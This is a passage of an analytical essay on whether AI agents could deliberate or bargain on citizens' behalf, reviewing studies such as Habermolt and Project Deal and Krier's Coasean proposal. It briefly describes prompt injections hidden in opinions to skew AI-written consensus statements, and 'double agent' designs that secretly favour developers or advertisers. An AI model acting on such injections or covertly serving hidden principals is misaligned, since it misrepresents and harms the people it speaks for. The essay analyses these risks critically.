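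The best model predicted 76.7 percent of the choices correctly, compared with 50 percent expected from random guessing. A harder baseline was the "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always prefer Lula's policies and people on the right always prefer Bolsonaro's. When left-wing volunteers compared one of Lula's policies with a policy from outside his programme, the rule was right 71 percent of the time and all six models were right at least 80 percent of the time. The models also predicted choices between two policies of the same candidate, which the rule cannot predict, with 65 to 77 percent accuracy.

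However, the models had no data on the second group's other choices, so this tested how well they could predict the choices of types of voters rather than individuals. All six were more accurate for liberals and for college-educated people. Some also gave inconsistent answers when the researchers swapped the order of the two policies.

The predictions were more useful for describing the whole group. A random sample of 5 percent, or about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30 percent of the variation in how popular the policies were among all 267. Adding one model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining volunteers raised this to about 75 percent. Individual errors can cancel out in a total, as they did for the million voters, but an accurate total does little for a person whose agent misrepresented their views.

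The rest of the 2026 thesis studies politicians instead of citizens. Gudiño-Rosero built agents for Swiss lawmakers from their speeches, votes and documents between 2003 and 2023, and had agents from the same party deliberate on twelve proposals that later went to a popular vote. The agents' statements often covered more of the views within a party than its official communications did, though mainly for parties of the left and centre. This comparison measures how broad a statement is, which doesn't show whether the lawmakers would have signed it.

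Other researchers gave their agents much more information. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) tested agents based on two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. These agents became known for being 85 percent accurate. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this figure is the agents' accuracy divided by how accurately participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later, not the share of answers the agents got right. If an agent matches 68 percent of a person's original answers and the person repeats 80 percent of them, the agent scores 85 percent.

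The interview's contribution is less clear. *Identity from the Outside* reports a score of about 70 percent for agents that knew only demographic facts, while *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports 74 percent for those agents and 83 percent for agents with an interview. The interview therefore added between 9 and 15 points. Accuracy also varied a lot by question. The agents matched 60 percent of people's answers about government spending on the environment but only 33 percent on space exploration, which is no better than random guessing among the three possible answers.

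An agent can also score well by always giving the popular answer. If 80 percent of people favour a policy, an agent that always says yes is right 80 percent of the time but misrepresents the other 20 percent. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) checked for this by measuring how well agents could tell one person's answer from another's. Giving agents detailed personal information helped, but the correlation between people's answers and their agents' answers was still weak, about the same as that between height and intelligence.

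Such an agent may still be better than no representation for someone who would never have taken part, as long as its errors do not consistently favor one side. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), which Landemore co-wrote, suggests using agents to express shareholders' preferences. Mistaken votes do less harm in a company than in a decision about war.

### People who watched their own agents

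In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 Americans what it was like to have an agent speak for them. Participants divided a budget among four AI safety priorities. On privacy, for example, the money could go to consent rules, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, or personal ownership of data. Each participant tried three methods, each on a different topic: joining a discussion themselves, having an agent interview them and speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the budget alone.

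Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them and 6.1 with the single AI. The paper reports that agents closed 68 percent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, but that figure comes from a separate questionnaire. On the ten-point scale, the agents closed about half of the gap. Participants rated the agents' discussion almost as fair as the one they joined themselves.

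The study did not measure prediction error. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, so perceived inaccuracy did not explain why they preferred to speak for themselves. Even people who thought their agent had been accurate felt a difference between speaking and being represented, and one complained of having "no agency in the discussion". In the direct discussion, the other four members were AI agents playing invented people. When the researchers asked about a discussion with other humans, participants split evenly between preferring that discussion and preferring to use an agent.

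Anthis and colleagues also studied what gives an agent influence, using 5,947 discussions in which a language model played the people as well. They measured how similar the final budget was to the one each person wanted. For example, if a person wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and the group settles on 25 percent for everything, the differences add up to 40 points. Subtracting half of that from 100 gives a similarity of 80.

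By this measure, people got more of what they wanted if they told their agent to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. Claude Opus 5 gave its users more influence than the other four models did, and Mistral Large gave its users less. A citizen with a better model or better instructions could therefore have more say than others. Eighty percent of the human participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

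An attacker could use a prompt injection, which hides an instruction to the AI inside an ordinary-looking opinion. Gudiño-Rosero simulated such attacks on AI-written consensus statements. The attacks' success depended on how evenly opinion was divided and on the attacker's rhetoric. They worked less well on models that reasoned before answering.

### Agents that drift towards one view

An agent that describes its user accurately at the start of a discussion may not by the end. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, an older model, play 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats. The agents debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, and rated how serious each problem was from 0 to 10. To find the model's own leaning, the researchers added an agent told only that it was an American.

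The partisan agents moved towards that agent's position, even in debates it did not join. Republican agents became more moderate when they talked only to other Republican agents, whereas people who talk only to like-minded people tend to become more extreme. When the researchers retrained a model to have a different political leaning, its agents shifted that way even though their instructions had not changed.

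Groups of agents can also develop a bias that no single agent has, so testing each agent alone is not enough to detect it. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, paired agents at random and rewarded them for choosing the same letter. Groups of 24 and groups of 200 soon settled on one letter. In some tests with two letters, agents had no preference in their first round, yet the groups kept settling on the same one. The bias came from how agents reacted to their history. After one mixed record of successes and failures, they chose M 85 percent of the time, but after the same record with the letters swapped, they chose Q only 45 percent of the time. The game used arbitrary letters, and it is uncertain how much the result carries over to politics.

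Newer models have not solved the problem. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), Jang, Min and colleagues put agents based on six recent models into groups of six to discuss Korean policy questions. With the main model, groups reached similar final positions on six of seven questions, whether their members had started out all in favour, all against or evenly split. With five of the six models, groups reached nearly the same positions even when the agents could not see one another's messages, so much of the apparent persuasion was not caused by the discussion.

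Jang and colleagues then recreated a 2017 Deliberative Poll in which South Koreans considered whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Among panel members who took a side, support for resuming construction was 57.0 percent at the start and 59.2 percent at the end. The researchers built 498 agents from the records of real respondents. With each of the six models they tested, support after the agents' debates was between 31 and 49 percent, which reversed the panel's decision. Adding more agents would not cancel out these errors, because they all lean the same way.

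A real delegate might drift less, because these agents knew only each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. Restating an agent's starting position in one line made it change sides much less often, but an agent that keeps to its instructions in this way is no longer weighing what it hears.

Agents also agree easily. Anthis and colleagues first ran 1,000 discussions in which agents wrote a general policy on governing groups of AI agents. Every discussion finished at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. Real disagreements appeared only after the researchers gave the agents a fixed sum of money to divide.

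### How Habermolt works

Low and colleagues built the public platform Habermolt to study how delegates work for real users. An agent first interviews its user and writes down what seems worth remembering. This memory is an ordinary text document that the agent uses in every discussion.

The user sets how often the agent looks for new discussions. Each time, it reviews the open ones and joins those for which its memory seems sufficient. It then writes a short opinion on the user's behalf without asking them. Users can also send the agent to a particular discussion, but it interviews them about the topic first. People who already have an agent elsewhere can connect it to the platform.

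Agents can read all the opinions in a discussion and propose a common statement if they think something important is missing. Every agent ranks all the proposed statements, and the platform picks a winner with the Schulze method, the rule the Habermas Machine uses. To see what it does when majorities run in a circle, suppose the agents of the thirty households rank three options for the road:

| Households | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
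|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Full closure | School hours | Open road |
| 10 | School hours | Open road | Full closure |
| 8 | Open road | Full closure | School hours |

Full closure beats school hours by 20 to 10, school hours beat the open road by 22 to 8, and the open road beats full closure by 18 to 12. The Schulze method compares chains of such victories, and a chain's strength is the number of votes for the winning side in its narrowest victory. The chain from full closure through school hours to the open road has victories of 20 and 22, so its strength is 20. The open road beats full closure directly with a strength of only 18, so full closure ranks higher. Full closure also ranks above school hours, because its direct victory has a strength of 20 and the best chain in the other direction has a strength of 18, so full closure wins. When three options beat each other in a circle, the method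 in effect ignores the narrowest majority.

Small errors by the agents can change this result. If the agents of three households in the first row swapped their users' first and second choices, full closure would beat school hours by only 17 to 13. That would then be the narrowest majority, and school hours would win.

Discussions on Habermolt have no fixed end. When someone proposes a new statement, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking until each agent next reviews its choices, and then recalculates the winner. Users can edit their agent's memory, opinion, ranking and statements. Every week they receive an email about the agent action that an AI selects as most likely to have misrepresented them.

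### What happened on the platform

By May 2026, Habermolt had 159 agents, which had written 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. To check whether opinions reflected individual users, Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were in meaning, where 1 is the highest score. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those they wrote after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users had connected from elsewhere scored 0.747, so the similarity probably did not come from the platform's choice of model.

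This suggests that agents give the model's usual answer when they know little about their user's view of the topic. But the evidence is indirect. Only 33 opinions came after a topic interview, and users who completed one may have had more distinctive views to begin with. Similarity is also a poor measure of how faithfully an agent represents its user, because users who agree should have similar opinions, and an agent can write something original that its user does not believe. Opinions from agents with longer memories were slightly more like the others, so a longer memory did not help.

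Low and colleagues also compared Habermolt's winning statements with those from nine other methods, using ten discussions. Two AI judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, decided which of two statements would represent each agent better, and scored from 1 to 5 how easily a policymaker could act on a statement. The results for three of the methods were:

| Method | Preferred to the baseline (OpenAI judge) | Preferred to the baseline (Anthropic judge) | How actionable (OpenAI judge) | How actionable (Anthropic judge) |
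|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI summarises all opinions (baseline) | – | – | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| One AI summarises and must be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Habermolt | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |

Low and colleagues conclude that representative statements tend to be vague, because naming a deadline or a responsible body loses some supporters. That is plausible, but the size of the trade-off depends on the judge. The OpenAI judge rated the specific statements much less representative than Habermolt's, while the Anthropic judge rated them almost as representative and nearly twice as actionable. No user rated any of the statements, so it is hard to know which judge was more accurate.

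In the least encouraging result, only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the platform's own service had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked. Correcting an agent's memory changes only what it does afterwards, so users have to find and fix its past opinions one by one. If an agent joined 1,000 discussions a year and its user spent two minutes checking each, the checking would take more than 33 hours and use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

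Habermolt's agents write and rank but do not talk to one another directly. Agents do talk to one another on Moltbook, a site resembling Reddit where only AI agents can participate. It has over two million registered agents, according to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026). But *Form Without Function* (2026) found that a small minority wrote most of the content and that most comments answered the original post or a direct reply to it. The longest chain of replies was 48 levels deep, but such chains were rare. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the site may only superficially imitate human discussion. Moltbook's agents do not represent particular people, so this is weak evidence about delegates, but it does show that millions of agents will not necessarily deliberate just because they can reply to one another.

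### When only the agent hears the arguments

Deliberation is supposed to give people a chance to change their minds, but an absent person hears none of the arguments. A delegate could try to react to each argument as its user would have. Jarrett and colleagues' standard would require this, because the group's decision may depend on who would have been persuaded.

Current agents seem to be bad at this. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, compared five models with 526 Americans who took part in a Deliberative Poll in 2019. They built an agent for each person from 13 characteristics, though they used only 100 of these agents for three of the models. The agents read balanced briefings and answered the same questions before and after. Five of these questions measured hostility towards the other political party on a scale from 0 to 10:

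| Group | Average change in hostility |
|---|---|
| People | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

People became slightly less hostile, while the agents either became more hostile, changed five to seven times as much as people did, or hardly changed. The comparison is not quite fair, since the people had also met in small groups and questioned experts, while the agents only read the briefings. Stronger evidence comes from a second test, in which Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with articles about subjects such as pasta and chess. The GPT and Gemini agents both became 0.75 points less hostile, a change that arguments about politics could not have caused.

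These models are at least a year old, but Jang and colleagues found a related problem in newer ones. They gave agents an argument against their position on the reactors and varied only the label for its source. In all six models, fewer agents changed sides when the label named another participant than when there was no label. When the label presented the argument as the agent's own earlier message, between 81 and 93 percent changed sides. This tendency to discount other participants and follow their own messages makes the agents poorly suited to a discussion.

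Better models may learn to predict how a particular person would respond. An agent that correctly dropped the nurse's objection after hearing about the key would meet the standard, because the group would make the same decision as if the nurse had been in the room. But the standard doesn't cover what the nurse understands about the decision, and the nurse would learn only that their agent had agreed to the closure.

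Designers could forbid agents from changing their users' positions. This would prevent drift and unpleasant surprises, but the platform would then only aggregate the views users held before the discussion.

A more promising design would have the agent report the argument back to the person it represents. It could tell the nurse about the key in one line and ask whether that settles the matter. The nurse would get a reply, could change their mind, and would need only a few seconds. Anthis and colleagues offer some evidence that people can learn from a discussion their agent conducts. After these discussions, participants' own preferred budgets had changed by 13.9 percentage points on average, compared with 15.4 points when they spoke for themselves. However, the participants were not really absent, because they rated the discussions as they happened. Nobody answered twice without a discussion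 in between, so some of the change may also be the ordinary inconsistency of people dividing up a budget.

Low and colleagues cannot yet say whether Habermolt changes its users' minds, because the platform does not record why a user edits an opinion. They suggest asking users to choose between "my agent got this wrong" and "I have changed my mind", which would at least separate the agent's errors from persuasion.

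Reporting arguments back to users also takes up their attention. If an agent took part in 100 discussions a year and found five serious arguments in each, its user would have 500 to consider. At five minutes each, that would take almost 42 hours, slightly more than a member of the Snohomish assembly spent on a single question. It would be a good use of a working week, but few people would do it without pay. An agent could avoid the problem by trading concessions within limits its user has set, since bargaining does not require anyone to change their mind.

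## Whether bargaining between AI agents could replace deliberation

People can settle a conflict without persuading one another if one side pays the other enough. *The Problem of Social Cost*, by the economist Ronald Coase (1960), gives the example of a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbour's farm, where a third steer destroys $3 worth of crops a year. Suppose the steer would earn its owner $2. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, he loses money by keeping the steer, so he gets rid of it. If the law lets cattle roam, the farmer can offer him $2.50 to remove it, and he does better by accepting. The steer goes under either rule, and one that earned $4 would stay under either, so the law determines who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

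Coase made clear that this holds only if there are no transaction costs, which are the costs of finding everyone affected, agreeing terms with each of them and making sure they all keep to the deal. These costs might be close to zero for two neighbours, but not for a factory and the 10,000 people who breathe its smoke.

Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that governments use blanket rules largely because transaction costs are high, and that AI agents could nearly eliminate those costs. ARIA, a British government research agency, is already funding work on the idea. Its programme thesis (Obadia, 2026) describes a future in which agents represent people faithfully and can cheaply negotiate and verify agreements for them.

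### A price for each truck

In Krier's proposal, everyone has an agent that knows their preferences in detail, such as that they will put up with loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday. The agents strike millions of small deals in the background. In one of his examples, a delivery truck's agent is planning a route, and a child with asthma lives on one of the possible streets. The family's agent sets a price for diesel fumes, and the truck's agent decides whether to pay it or take another route.

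As an example with invented prices, suppose the street has thirty households. The family's agent asks for $6 per truck, ten other agents ask for 20 cents each, and the other nineteen ask for nothing, so driving through costs $8. The table shows what happens on a day when the short cut would save the truck $9 and on a day when it would save $5.

| Saving to the truck | Residents have a right to clean air | Trucks have a right to pass | Trucks have the right, and the family can afford only $1 |
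|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | It pays $8 and drives through | It drives through for nothing | It drives through for nothing |
| $5 | It takes another route | Residents pay it between $5 and $8 to take another route | Residents can offer only $3, so it drives through |

In the second and third columns, the truck uses the street on the same day under either rule, which is Coase's result. Krier concedes the exception shown in the last column, which matters a great deal in politics.

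The case for such a system is strong where it applies. A vote would count the family as one household in thirty, although it has far more at stake than the other twenty-nine. A ban would stop the truck even on a day when the short cut is worth more than the harm. If an emergency vehicle or a woman in labour needed the street, the agents could drop the price to zero. If the thirty households and the driver each had to negotiate in person for five minutes, they would spend more than two and a half hours in total on a deal that leaves the driver $1 better off. The agents save them this time, and nobody has to read anyone else's opinion, so the system avoids the limit that people's attention places on every large discussion.

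Krier would have agents negotiate over what he calls community values in a separate mode, in which each person has an equal vote, however rich they are. His example of such a value is the character of a neighbourhood. Yet when he discusses a developer who wants to put up an ugly building in a residential area, he has the developer's agent look for the price at which every homeowner would agree. The inconsistency matters because somebody has to decide which questions are settled by payment and which by a vote. The developer would rather pay, but residents with little money might prefer a vote, and their agents can't use bargaining to decide whether the question should be bargained over.

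### The neighbour who holds out

If every homeowner has to agree, any one of them can demand a very large payment. Krier suggests that homeowners form a bargaining club in which each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He says homeowners would do best to answer honestly, because exaggerating could make the deal fail and everyone receives the same clearing price anyway.

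That depends on how the club sets the price. Suppose 29 owners would accept $5,000, one needs $10,000, and the developer would pay up to $15,000 each. If all must agree, all receive the same amount, and everyone answers honestly, the price is $10,000. But any owner who guessed the developer's limit could claim to need $14,000 and collect $4,000 more. The club could let a majority bind the rest, but then the deal would no longer be voluntary. Negotiating faster doesn't solve this problem, because people would still know things about themselves that others don't. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that even with one buyer and one seller, no voluntary procedure can in general guarantee every trade that would benefit both, unless somebody subsidises it.

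Krier adds two safeguards. People who habitually name extreme prices would lose voting weight or pay a regular tax on the price they claim. At a 1 percent rate, a homeowner who demanded $10 million would owe $100,000 a year. People who veto a project would also have to compensate everyone the veto hurts, such as tenants who would have paid lower rents. The tax would deter bluffing, but it would fall just as heavily on the family with the asthmatic child, whose high price is sincere.

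### Sixty-nine people and their agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents that bargained over real goods for real people. In December 2025, the company's model, Claude, interviewed 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee had a budget of $100. Their agents then posted offers and haggled on the company's messaging system without consulting them.

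Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50 percent chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People exchanged goods based on the deals from only one of the all-Opus markets. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that got a participant the same snowboard they already owned.

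Anthropic compared prices for the same items across the four markets and estimated that Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic notes that the estimates may be somewhat too high because the agents chose which deals to make.

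People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a split that could easily be due to chance.

The survey had only 28 participants, though, so it could have missed a moderate preference. The fairness averages could also hide complaints if the ends of the scale stood for buyer and seller, because the ratings of Haiku users who overpaid and those who sold too cheaply would cancel out. But participants saw the results of all four markets before they answered. An ordinary customer, who sees only their own deals, would find it even harder to tell that a better agent could have got them more.

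### From second-hand goods to politics

Project Deal is good evidence that agents can find partners, haggle and close deals in ordinary language after a very short interview. It reveals much less about politics. A person who dislikes the price of a bike can decline to buy it, and the sale hardly affects anyone else, whereas a law also binds people who reject it. All the participants had the same budget, so the market couldn't show what happens when one side is much richer. Anthropic could also use prices to measure which agents did worse, but a compromise on the voting age has no price, so it would be harder to find out whose agent had given away too much.

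Results from 69 agents also couldn't show what would happen with millions. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes a simulated market in which customers look for service providers. When every customer had an agent, providers received five times as many requests, the share they answered fell from 48 to 2 percent, and the total benefit dropped by 88 percent. Introducing prices recovered most of the loss, which supports Krier's confidence in prices.

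In politics, that remedy has a drawback. One reader of Krier's essay, which the Cosmos Institute published, pointed out in a comment that some transaction costs are useful because people reveal what they really want by overcoming them. A council learns much more from forty people who come out on a wet evening to oppose a building than it would from forty thousand objections sent overnight by agents. It could charge a fee for each objection, but then it would hear mainly from people who could afford the fee.

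### What a price leaves out

Bargaining takes what people want as given, which was Elster's complaint about treating politics as a market. In the dispute over the closed road, suppose the nurse believes the closure would make an ambulance late, so the nurse's agent won't accept it for less than $500. If the supporters can raise only $400, the road stays open, even though the nurse would have dropped the objection without payment after learning that ambulance crews have a key.

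Bargaining can pass on some arguments. The supporters' agents have a good reason to mention the key, since it would save them money. But bargainers have a reason to share only the facts that improve their own terms. Once the nurse's agent knew about the key, it could get more for the nurse by hiding that the worry had gone and settling for $300.

Krier's better defence is that prices can express things people find hard to put into words. A parent may not be able to explain to strangers how much quiet a newborn needs, but an agent that has watched the parent make choices can put a price on it. He also expects each agent to keep up as its user's values change. But people's values often change because they meet someone who disagrees with them, and these agents would resolve most disagreements before their users heard of them. Krier's market would be a sophisticated way to efficiently aggregate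 beliefs people already hold. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* observes that engineers who build AI tend to favour this approach.

### Money and better agents

In the last column of the truck table, the child is just as ill as in the other columns, but the truck drives through because the family is poor. Krier acknowledges this effect, writing that a poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because the farmer needs cash now.

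He also expects agents to help the poor by letting them form coalitions. If a factory wants to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could instantly agree on a joint price. This would be an improvement for people who now receive no offer. But suppose residents of a poor district would accept $50 each and residents of a rich one would want $500. With 10,000 residents in each, the factory would have to pay $500,000 in the poor district and $5 million in the rich one, so it would build in the poor district even if the smoke did equal harm in both.

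Unequal agents could widen the gap. In Project Deal, the stronger model's advantage as a seller was about 13 percent of the average price. If the same percentage applied to street fees, a household that collected $2 a day could lose nearly $100 a year by using a weaker agent, without any single deal looking unfair. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn of an arms race that favours people with more computing power, data and skill. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, note that if more computing power makes agents perform better, a good agent could cost more when the stakes are higher, although they expect the benefit of extra quality to level off.

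Krier answers that governments could give everyone a basic agent, through vouchers like those Sweden uses for schools, or an allowance of computing power to use as they like. He also points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. The comparison is poor because one person's better phone doesn't make other people's calls worse, while a better bargaining agent gains partly at the other side's expense. Vouchers are a more serious answer and might make the agents roughly equal. But people would still have unequal wealth, and the truck gets through because the family has too little money to stop it.

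### Questions that come before any trade

Before the truck and the residents can bargain, somebody has to decide whether residents have a right to clean air or trucks have a right to pass. Krier accepts that agents cannot make this choice, which he calls constitutional. He would start from the rights that existing law has built up over centuries and leave changes to democratic politics, which he thinks agents could improve. He also accepts that some risks have no price, so the state would have to forbid people from making a devastating pathogen, whatever they offered to pay. The state's courts would also still have to enforce contracts.

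These concessions are sensible, and they leave agents plenty to do in a country with settled laws about noise, parking and deliveries, but much less on questions that concern the whole world. No settled law determines whether a rice farmer has a right to an unaltered monsoon or a hot city has a right to cooler air. Coase stressed that harm runs in both directions. Spraying reflective particles might hurt the farmer, and a ban on spraying might hurt the city. Whichever side starts with the right can demand payment from the other. Billions of people therefore have a stake in how these rights are assigned, which must be decided before any bargaining begins.

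The parties also have to agree on whose interests count. People born a century from now will live with the results, but they have no agents. Someone could appoint agents for them, but people alive today would have to write the instructions. Bargaining also can't establish whether spraying would weaken the monsoon, even if two agents agree to insure against that risk or split its cost.

### Whose agent is it?

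Most people will use an agent built by a company that may have its own interests. Stocker and Lehr discuss "double agents", which appear to serve the user while subtly favouring "shadow principals" such as the developer or an advertiser. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. Bowling-shoe agents are convenient and often better at the platform's tasks, but the platform can use them to steer people towards what it wants to sell.

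In politics, the equivalent might be an agent supplied to residents by a company that builds data centres. The agent would settle disputes over data centres for slightly less than residents could have got. The company wouldn't have to interfere with any other issue, and no single settlement would look suspicious.

Krier relies on competition to prevent this. He describes an agent's loyalties as a set of nested dolls, with the law on the outside, the provider's terms inside it and the user at the centre. Users who dislike a provider's terms can choose another, and he expects them to spot and abandon disloyal agents quickly because switching will take almost no effort. Project Deal gives reason to doubt this, because people are unlikely to leave an agent whose failings they haven't noticed.

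Independent testing would help, and Stocker and Lehr call for systems that measure the outcomes of bargaining between agents and detect when an agent is not serving its user. *AI Mediators* (2026) goes further and argues that researchers, companies and regulators should shape the design of agents to promote goals such as fairness and stability. Both ideas seem more promising than competition alone, but they would give testers and regulators a lot of power over the bargaining, and the public would have to decide what counts as fair.

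### Promises that the powerful can break

A court can enforce a contract between a trucking company and the residents of a street, but no court can hold a sovereign government to its promises in the same way. Suppose a government pays coastal villages to accept a dam and promises them a share of the revenue for fifty years. Once the dam is built, the government can stop paying. Krier takes this problem from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calls it the political Coase theorem. Deals that would benefit everyone can fail because people with political power cannot credibly promise not to misuse it later.

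Krier replies that when agents record every deal publicly, cheating becomes more embarrassing, and that software could audit public spending and look for corruption. This would help people catch a government that broke its word. They would still need some way to punish it, such as an election, a lawsuit or a strike, and most of these require many people to act together. In Minnesota, the factions of ISAIAH had met regularly for years before their dispute over abortion, and they stayed together through it. People whose agents had made a deal in half a second would have no such history.

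### Agents that vote and agents that draft

Several proposals give agents part of the work and leave the rest to people. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes a version of Hidalgo's augmented democracy in which each citizen's agent votes on every bill. Citizens would choose how much freedom to give their agents and could step in on any issue. The agents would vote rather than bargain, so a poor citizen's agent would count as much as a rich citizen's.

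Lavi assumes that developers will have solved errors and bias in the technology, and considers the problems that would remain. Public opinion can be fickle or manipulated, so more fundamental laws would need separate procedures, as constitutional changes do now. Lavi argues that people care less than they used to about keeping their political views secret, and may not need to keep them secret once power is widely distributed. This is the weakest part of the proposal, because a secret ballot also protects people from employers, relatives and neighbours, and an agent that could predict its owner's every vote would be very useful to any of them.

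Lavi's greatest worry is that leaders would have to build the system and then give up their power to it. The paper's only answer is a version of Pascal's wager, that developing the system gives it some chance of adoption and otherwise it has none.

*Constituency-sized AI congress?* (Helm-Burger, 2024) proposed that personal agents debate at great speed and draft the best compromises they can find, and that people then vote on the drafts. This has a clear advantage over Lavi's plan, because citizens would see a text and could reject it. One commenter worried that the negotiations would be too complex for people to check what their agents had done. Helm-Burger answered that users could tell their agents to be blunter and less strategic. But in Anthis and colleagues' simulated discussions, less cooperative agents got their users more of what they wanted, so people who chose a plain-speaking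 agent might get less. Another commenter, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, objected that democracy at its best also involves learning and perhaps changing one's mind, and Helm-Burger agreed that the idea was at best part of the solution.

Enríquez and colleagues oppose delegation. They prefer tools that find agreement among views people have already expressed over tools that write a consensus for them, and they worry that people who let AI form their opinions will become worse at reasoning for themselves. As evidence against delegation, they cite an experiment in which letting people hand their votes to others worked less well than either having everyone vote or letting people abstain. The delegates in that experiment were not personal AI agents, so the result is only indirect evidence about Lavi's proposal.

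| Proposal | What agents do | What people do | When people could change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krier | Trade, or negotiate with equal votes | State their preferences and limits | Mostly outside the system |
| Lavi | Vote on every bill | Instruct their agent and step in if they wish | When they step in |
| Helm-Burger | Debate and draft compromises | Vote on the drafts | Before the final vote |
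| Enríquez and colleagues | Inform, translate and summarise | Discuss and decide | Throughout |

The proposals lower in the table keep more of what makes deliberation valuable, but they require more of people's time. Enríquez and colleagues say much more about the falling cost of computing than about where millions of people would find the time to listen and think. Helm-Burger's plan would take less time, but voters might still approve a long compromise without reading it, for the reasons Downs gave.

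It is also hard to distinguish helping people from replacing them. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* argues that the same tool can strengthen a skill in one setting and substitute for it in another. For example, an agent that drafts a compromise might prompt neighbors to debate an issue, or it might let them avoid the debate.

### Do citizens owe one another a human answer?

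Even a perfectly accurate and loyal agent might leave something out. In *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, the political theorist Lowry Pressly notes that scholars have written a lot about how AI may affect representation and policymaking but relatively little about how it may affect the experience of being a citizen. Pressly asks what people might lose and gain if they deliberated with machines.

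If AI agents bargain for them, citizens may stop giving one another reasons for the laws they impose, which Lafont thinks they owe one another. If the nurse's neighbours vote to close the road, they are the ones who owe the nurse an explanation. A program could probably write a better one than any of them. But if none of the neighbours has read it, the nurse has an argument that perhaps nobody on the street believes, and no neighbour to convince that it is wrong.

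People already speak through lawyers and members of parliament, and few would say that a client wrongs the other side by not attending in person. An AI agent could do the same job if it gave reasons its user really held and reported the other side's answers back. The user would then still be taking part, but would have to spend the time that delegation was supposed to save.

Defenders of bargaining have a stronger reply, which is that if the supporters offer the nurse $500 and the nurse freely accepts, they have not forced anything on the nurse and may not owe any further justification. Consent can replace reasons in this way only where people can refuse. This works for the sale of a bike, and it can work for a truck on a street where every household has named its price. But among eight billion people, some would reject spraying at any price. A government that sprayed anyway would be imposing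 it on them, and would still owe them reasons even though they had been offered money.

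## What deliberation by a whole population would require

Citizens who owe one another reasons also need a time and place to exchange them. The most detailed plan for doing this across a whole country is *Deliberation Day* (2004), in which Ackerman and Fishkin propose a national holiday two weeks before each major national election. Voters who chose to attend would meet in local schools and community centres, and each would receive $150 for the day. The holiday would last two days, with half the electorate off work on each, so that the economy could keep running.

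### A holiday for discussing the election

The New York Review of Books describes the timetable. Participants watch a televised debate between national politicians, then split at random into groups of fifteen and spend an hour working out what they still want to know. They take their questions to an assembly of about 500 people, where local party representatives answer them until lunch. The afternoon follows the same pattern, and at five o'clock everyone signs out and collects a cheque. Each group has a leader who acts much like the foreman of a jury. This avoids a serious staffing problem, because 50 million participants would form more than three million groups.

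In a group of fifteen, each person can speak for four minutes in an hour. An assembly of 500 contains about 33 such groups, so if each group asks one question in an hour-long session, the parties have less than two minutes to answer each one. A good argument made in one school would reach another only if a journalist or a candidate repeated it. But unlike designs in which AI drafts the result, the plan doesn't require participants to agree on a text or anyone to summarise what they said, because they all vote in the same election two weeks later.

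Ackerman and Fishkin also expect the holiday to change how politicians behave. Candidates would face tens of millions of voters who had spent a full day in discussion, so they could no longer rely on ten-second advertisements or polls of first impressions. No country has tried such a holiday, so this remains a prediction.

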